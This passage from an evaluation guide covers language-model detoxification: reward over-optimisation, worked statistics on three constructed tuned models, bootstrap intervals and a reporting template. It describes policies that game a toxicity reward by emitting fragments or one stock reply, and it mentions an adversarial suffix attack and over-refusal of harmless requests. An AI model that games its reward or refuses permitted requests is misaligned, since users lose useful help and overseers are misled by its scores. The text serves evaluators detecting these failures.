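Bou and colleagues ran detoxification experiments that show what the usual training graphs look like. They trained six models of 70 million to about one billion parameters, using PPO, a KL penalty and the toxicity-based reward described in the background section. For nearly every model, mean reward rose and levelled off, the standard deviation of the reward fell, and the KL divergence grew before settling. On a fixed set of high-risk prompts, the share of toxic continuations fell from between 12% and 26% to 2% or less for most models.

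Successful detoxification should produce these results, but they don't prove that it happened. The toxic share measures much the same thing as the reward, so it is not an independent check. The falling standard deviation is weak evidence too, because a low mean toxicity leaves little room for spread. The standard deviation in a training log usually covers a batch of different prompts, so it can fall because the model now treats all prompts alike, even if its replies to each one are as varied as before.

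The models' own text is the best evidence that most of them still wrote sensibly. Pythia-70M, the smallest model, reached almost zero toxicity early, but its KL divergence rose far more than the others'. Bou and colleagues suspected that it had moved too far from the original model, so they read its continuations to check whether the text was still coherent and relevant.

#### A reward that produced fragments

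In the second part of the study, Bou and colleagues tried to recover the reward by pairing continuations from the original and detoxified models and looking for a reward function that preferred the detoxified ones. Many functions fit such data, and each new round of pairs rules out some of them. They trained Llama-3.2-1B again using the reward recovered after each of five rounds.

The reward from the first round was still poorly determined, and by the end of training on it, the model wrote incoherent text. Given the start of an angry sentence about writers who profit from other people's pain, it continued with only "Edit. And". Another continuation was "Mcument?)". With rewards from the second round onwards, the continuations were fluent and mostly on topic.

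Neither fragment contains an insult, so each would probably pass a toxicity check, but the first-round model was still more toxic overall than the later ones. Training in this part of the study used the recovered reward, so the original classifier served as a held-out score, and it did reveal a problem. If the classifier had been the reward, a model that wrote only harmless fragments could have scored very well.

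The reward's accuracy in ranking pairs of outputs might not have revealed the over-optimisation. In a separate comparison, a reward fitted in one round scored the detoxified continuation higher in 76.0% of pairs, compared with 75.2% for a reward fitted over five rounds. Gui and colleagues found ranking accuracy much more useful, but they measured it against correct answers across many reward models.

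### Telling improvement from collapse

Toxicity scores that are low and vary little could mean that the assistant is consistently helpful, that it writes fragments, or that it repeats one polite phrase. No single automatic check distinguishes all three. The table shows what I expect each check to catch.

| Check | Fragments such as "Edit. And" | One polite stock reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A different toxicity classifier | Probably not | No |
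| Fluency | Yes | No |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes | Usually |
| Diversity across prompts | Only if they repeat | Yes |
| KL divergence | Usually high | Depends on the phrase |
| Reading the outputs | Yes | Yes |

A different toxicity classifier is still worth running, because the policy may have learned to write insults that the first one misses. This is the most likely explanation if toxicity scores fall sharply on the first classifier but barely change on the second.

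To measure fluency, the evaluator can compute how probable each reply is under the reference model. Broken text gets a low probability, but a phrase repeated many times can get a high one, because its earlier appearances in the reply quickly raise the probability of the next. The evaluator should therefore count repeated phrases separately. The evaluator should also record reply length, since Gao and colleagues mention that optimised policies sometimes wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

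To test relevance, a judge can read a customer's message and two of the assistant's replies, one to that message and one to a different message, and pick the reply that belongs. If the judge is right only about half the time, the replies are generic. This test catches the stock phrase even though it is fluent. It doesn't show whether a relevant reply is correct or useful, which is why the staff ratings matter.

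Diversity needs measuring across prompts as well as within them. An assistant works well if it gives the same correct answer every time someone asks for the opening hours, but not if it gives that answer to every customer, whatever they ask. The within-prompt standard deviation of the reward is zero in both cases.

A policy that has collapsed to a single reply can have a lower KL divergence from the reference model than a good policy. The collapsed policy's divergence is log(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability of that reply under the reference model. This is 13.8 if the reference model gives the reply once in a million samples, but only 3.0 if it gives it 5% of the time. A good policy that gives only the best 1% of the reference model's replies, in their original proportions, has a divergence of 4.6. A sharp rise in KL divergence during training, as with Pythia-70M, is still a reason to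 look at the outputs.

Three groups of outputs are worth reading: a random sample, those with the highest proxy reward, and those on which the proxy and held-out score disagree most. The random sample shows what users will see. The other two groups make it easiest to find ways the policy exploits the proxy, and a few dozen outputs from each are often enough to recognise a stock phrase or a stream of fragments.

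### When both scores share a fault

A held-out score can reveal only errors that it doesn't share with the proxy. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts, each with a variance of 1: true quality, an error that both scorers make, and an error of its own. The held-out score combines the same true quality and shared error with a separate error of its own. The table shows the average gains from best-of-25 selection on the proxy.

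| Quantity | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| Proxy reward | 3.4 |
| Held-out score | 2.3 |
| True quality | 1.1 |

The held-out score shows that the proxy exaggerates the gain, but half of its own gain is false. If both scores wrongly reward something users dislike, such as long apologies, the held-out score can rise while true quality falls, and the graphs would then show no over-optimisation.

Two scorers are likely to share faults if they were trained on the same labels or started from the same language model. For example, Detoxify would be a weak check on a policy trained against Perspective, because Detoxify's training data also came from Jigsaw. A better second score uses a different kind of evidence, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a customer had to write again.

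Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their experiments. Their gold and proxy reward models all used the GPT-3 architecture, and they note that the resulting correlations may make their results a poor guide to real settings. Their gold model is also correct by definition, so the experiments can't measure errors in the labels. Human ratings have faults too, and Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

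Looking for disagreements between the scorers can't reveal a fault they share. The evaluator should therefore also ask people, preferably ones who can check the result, to rate a random sample of the outputs that both scorers score highly. For the customer-service assistant, the raters would check whether the customer received the refund, since both scorers might give a high score to a reply that only promises one.

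The held-out score also loses some of its independence when developers use it to choose between models. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and their held-out scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the checkpoint with the highest score will look 1.9 points better than it is. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes this bias. It doesn't remove the scorer's systematic errors, so developers who keep choosing models by the same held-out score gradually optimise for those errors too.

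## A worked comparison of three tuned models, and how to report it

In this constructed example, a company tunes its customer-service assistant in three ways, producing models A, B and C. For each prompt, it samples 25 replies at temperature 1 without truncation, and a classifier scores each reply for toxicity from 0 to 1. Staff rate how useful the replies are, also from 0 to 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose every prompt has the same distribution of scores.

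| Model | Toxicity of sampled replies | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.05 (80% of replies), 0.30 (15%), 0.90 (5%) | 0.9 |
| A | 0.02 (97%), 0.90 (3%) | 0.9 |
| B | 0.02 (always the same stock reply) | 0.2 |
| C | 0.02 (90%), 0.10 (10%) | 0.9 |

### The arithmetic

The reference model's mean toxicity is

$$0.80(0.05)+0.15(0.30)+0.05(0.90)=0.130$$

The average of its squared scores is 0.0560. Subtracting 0.130² leaves a variance of 0.0391, so the standard deviation is 0.198.

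For the expected maximum, we need the chance that all 25 scores stay at or below each level. It is 0.80²⁵ = 0.0038 for a level of 0.05 and 0.95²⁵ = 0.2774 for 0.30. The highest score is therefore 0.05 with probability 0.0038, 0.30 with probability 0.2736 and 0.90 with probability 0.7226:

$$0.0038(0.05)+0.2736(0.30)+0.7226(0.90)=0.733$$

Model A gives 25 clean replies with probability 0.97²⁵ = 0.467, so its expected maximum is 0.467(0.02) + 0.533(0.90) = 0.489. Model C's 25 replies all score 0.02 with probability 0.90²⁵ = 0.072, so its expected maximum is 0.072(0.02) + 0.928(0.10) = 0.094.

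| Statistic | Reference | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy toxicity | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.130 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Within-prompt standard deviation | 0.198 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Expected lowest of 25 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Expected highest of 25 | 0.733 | 0.489 | 0.020 | 0.094 |
| At least one of 25 above 0.5 | 72% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Usefulness | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

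### What separates the models

The greedy score is the same for all three tuned models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports a similar result for real models, with uniformly strong safety scores at temperature 0 and three replies per prompt. The lowest toxicity among 25 replies, and therefore the best-of-25 reward, doesn't distinguish A, B and C either.

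Model A's mean toxicity is 64% below the reference model's, but the share of severely toxic replies fell only from 5% to 3%. Nearly four-fifths of the improvement in the mean came from milder replies becoming slightly more polite. The expected maximum of 0.489 shows that severe toxicity remains, and the at-least-once rate shows it more plainly: more than half of the prompts still draw a severely toxic reply within 25 attempts.

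Staff ratings are not a reliable way to find this failure, because on a scale from 0 to 1, changes in 3% of replies can shift the average by at most 0.03.

The gap between the maximum and mean scores, divided by the standard deviation, is 2.9 for model A and 2.8 for model C, compared with 1.97 for normally distributed scores. A high ratio shows that the highest scores are rare, but not that they are bad. Model C's worst replies score only 0.10, so its high ratio is harmless.

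On toxicity alone, model B is at least as good as model C on every line of the table, and a developer who selected models by toxicity would choose it. Its standard deviation of zero hints that its replies may all be the same, but doesn't prove it, since varied and helpful replies can all get the same score. The usefulness ratings show that B is much worse, and a count of different replies shows that this is because B gives the same reply to all 400 different messages.

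Suppose C is an earlier checkpoint and B a later one from the same training run. Mean reward rises from −0.028 to −0.020 while usefulness falls from 0.9 to 0.2, which is over-optimisation. Verma mentions a real run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### When the toxicity is on a few prompts

So far every prompt has carried the same risk. Now suppose that 90% of prompts never draw a toxic reply from model A, and the other 10% draw one 30% of the time. The greedy score and the mean are unchanged, but the expected maximum falls from 0.489 to

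$$0.90(0.02)+0.10(0.90)=0.108$$

This is close to model C's 0.094, even though customers who send one of the risky messages are abused nearly a third of the time. The at-least-once rate still separates the models clearly, at 10% for A and zero for C. Evaluators should therefore report both the at-least-once rate and the expected maximum, and list the prompts with the highest toxic rates.

This kind of concentration is common enough to plan for. In Larsen's tests of harmful requests, a prompt was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same verdict. 89% of the 112 copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough, but an average over all of them would hide this large difference.

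### Patterns and next checks

The table compares a tuned model with its reference using the same prompts and settings. "Maximum" is the expected highest toxicity among *K* samples, and "spread" is the within-prompt standard deviation of toxicity.

| Greedy | Mean | Maximum | Spread | Held-out score | Likely reading | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | High | Wide | Steady | Rare toxic replies, as in A, or false alarms by the scorer | Read and rescore the most toxic replies |
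| Low | Low | Low | Zero or nearly zero | Falls | One stock reply, as in B | Compare replies to different prompts |
| Low | Low | Low | Small | Falls | Over-optimisation before full collapse | Score earlier checkpoints |
| Low | Low | Low | Small | Steady | Real improvement, as in C, or a fault that both scorers share | Have people rate replies that both scorers rate highly |
| Low | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | A safe token has only just become the most probable one | Look at the probabilities of the first few tokens |
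| Low | Higher | Higher | Wider | Any | Training has made the model less safe behind a safe greedy reply | Read samples from prompts that were clean before |
| High | Low | Low | Small | Steady | The greedy reply is unusual, perhaps because it repeats itself | Count replies that reach the length limit |

Each interpretation is only the most likely one. For example, if the scorer wrongly gave 0.90 to 3% of harmless replies, a perfectly safe model would get the same toxicity figures as model A.

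If a pattern changes when someone repeats the evaluation, Verma suggests first checking the sample size, the decoding settings and the code that extracts answers. Sample size is a common cause. One of Verma's own rankings, based on 36 samples, changed order with 500.

### Intervals from resampling prompts

Suppose the evaluator uses 400 prompts, which gives 10,000 sampled replies per model. Another 400 prompts would have given somewhat different results. To estimate how different, the evaluator can resample the prompts, a method known as a cluster bootstrap:

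1. Draw 400 prompts at random from the original 400, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all 25 replies to each drawn prompt together.
3. Recalculate the statistic.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) follows this procedure with 100 prompts and 100 outputs per prompt. It calculates the published values from the original data and uses resampling only to estimate their uncertainty.

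The evaluator should not resample the replies within each prompt as well. As explained earlier, sampling with replacement biases the expected maximum downwards.

Resampling single replies without regard to prompts is also a mistake. If model A's toxicity is concentrated on 10% of prompts, resampling replies gives a 95% interval for the mean of 0.043 to 0.049, while resampling whole prompts gives 0.038 to 0.055, which is almost three times as wide. Only about 40 of the 400 prompts are risky, and another set of 400 might easily contain 30 or 50.

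The size of the correction varies. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas, keeping related comparisons together widened the intervals by 11–27% but did not change the ranking of models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correction tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

Prompts can also be related to each other. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tests safety with many translations and rewordings of the same harmful requests. It resamples whole families of prompts because every version shares the content of the original request. If the company writes ten versions of each complaint, it should treat the ten as one unit when resampling.

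Resampling isn't always necessary. The mean, the expected maximum and the within-prompt standard deviation are all averages of one number per prompt. Miller recommends estimating the standard error of such an average by dividing the standard deviation of the per-prompt numbers by the square root of the number of prompts. With 400 prompts, the two methods should nearly agree. Resampling is more useful for statistics that are not simple averages, such as the ratio of the average gap to the average standard deviation.

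#### Small prompt sets and zero counts

Both methods give intervals that are too narrow when there are few prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of evaluations with known true values. With 100 independent yes/no questions, 95% intervals from the simple formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from resampling also contained it less than 95% of the time.

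Resampling fails more obviously when the count is zero. None of model C's 400 prompts drew a toxic reply, so every resample also contains zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. For yes/no results, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 400 runs from 0% to about 1%. The Wilson method suits the at-least-once rate when *n* = *K*, because each prompt then counts as either toxic or clean. Larsen uses Wilson intervals for shares of prompts and resampling for an average score.

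#### Comparing models on the same prompts

To compare a tuned model with its reference, the evaluator should subtract their results prompt by prompt and calculate a confidence interval for the average difference. Some prompts elicit the measured behaviour from both models, and subtracting removes much of this shared variation. If the two models' results have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if the results were uncorrelated.

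Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much pairing and averaging can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models need to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang studied only tests that mark each answer correct or incorrect, so the gain for toxicity could be different.

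Wang also warns against running the whole evaluation several times and reporting the spread of the results as the error. The prompts are the same in every run, so this spread includes only the randomness of sampling. For the concentrated version of model A, the standard deviation of the mean between runs would be 0.0013, whereas the standard error for new prompts of the same kind is 0.0042.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST, separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. It asks evaluators to state which they mean, since two models can differ clearly on a fixed set without a clear difference on the wider population. The company wants to know how the models will perform for future customers,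 so it needs to use the larger error.

In an example from Miller, a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Greedy decoding turns each chance into a definite right or wrong answer, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Sampling one answer per question gives the same total variance of 1/4, so greedy decoding is no more precise for estimating performance on new questions. Averaging many samples per question brings the variance down towards 1/12.

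*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired comparisons and repeated samples, so evaluators don't have to write this code themselves. The library also reads the output of two common evaluation tools.

### A reporting template

Official advice on reporting is recent and still developing. In January 2026 NIST released a draft guide for comment, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The paper mainly covers tests of ability and leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave badly, which would include toxicity tests, but most of its advice on sampling and reporting applies to both.

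The template below is filled in for model A, with its toxicity spread evenly over prompts. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Checkpoint, system prompt, chat template and numerical precision; one training run |
| Prompts | 400 customer messages, none used in training or in choosing settings |
| Decoding | Temperature 1, no top-p or top-k, at most 500 tokens; results at deployment settings in a second table |
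| Samples | *n* = 25 per prompt, *K* = 25 |
| Greedy toxicity | 0.02 (reference 0.05) |
| Mean toxicity | 0.046 [0.043, 0.049] (reference 0.130 [0.126, 0.134]) |
| Expected lowest toxicity | 0.02 (reference 0.05) |
| Expected highest toxicity | 0.489 [0.446, 0.532] (reference 0.733 [0.706, 0.759]) |
| At least one reply above 0.5 | 53% [48%, 58%] (reference 72% [68%, 76%]) |
| Within-prompt standard deviation | 0.150 (reference 0.198) |
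| Held-out score | Usefulness 0.9, rated by staff (reference 0.9) |
| Scorers | Name, version, date, threshold, full instructions, and agreement with human labels |
| Intervals | 2,000 resamples of whole prompts; Wilson for the at-least-once rate |

The International Network asks evaluators to state and justify the temperature and top-p, and to name the method that combines several replies into one result. It suggests averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk, and a report on toxicity needs both.

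The model's set-up belongs in the report because it can change the results a great deal. Beyer and colleagues tested an attack that adds a computer-generated string to harmful requests. It succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 77% of the time with the recommended set-up. With no further training, it succeeded 71% of the time when the model's weights were stored at lower precision, and 47% of the time when there was no system message.

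The scorer's instructions matter at least as much. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of the instructions for one judge model, and the harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing moved the rate by as much as 20 percentage points. A report that names the judge but omits its instructions therefore leaves out something that can affect the result more than the difference between two training methods. The intervals don't cover this uncertainty, because every resample uses the same judge and instructions.

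Held-out scores should cover harmless prompts that look risky, because an assistant that refuses everything would have excellent toxicity figures, as model B does. Beyer and colleagues recommend always reporting safety together with over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Their example of such a request is asking how to stab a balloon so that it pops.

Evaluators should also keep the full record of each run, because rescoring requires the original outputs. The International Network's list includes every input and output, the judge's replies, the model version and the exact version of the code.
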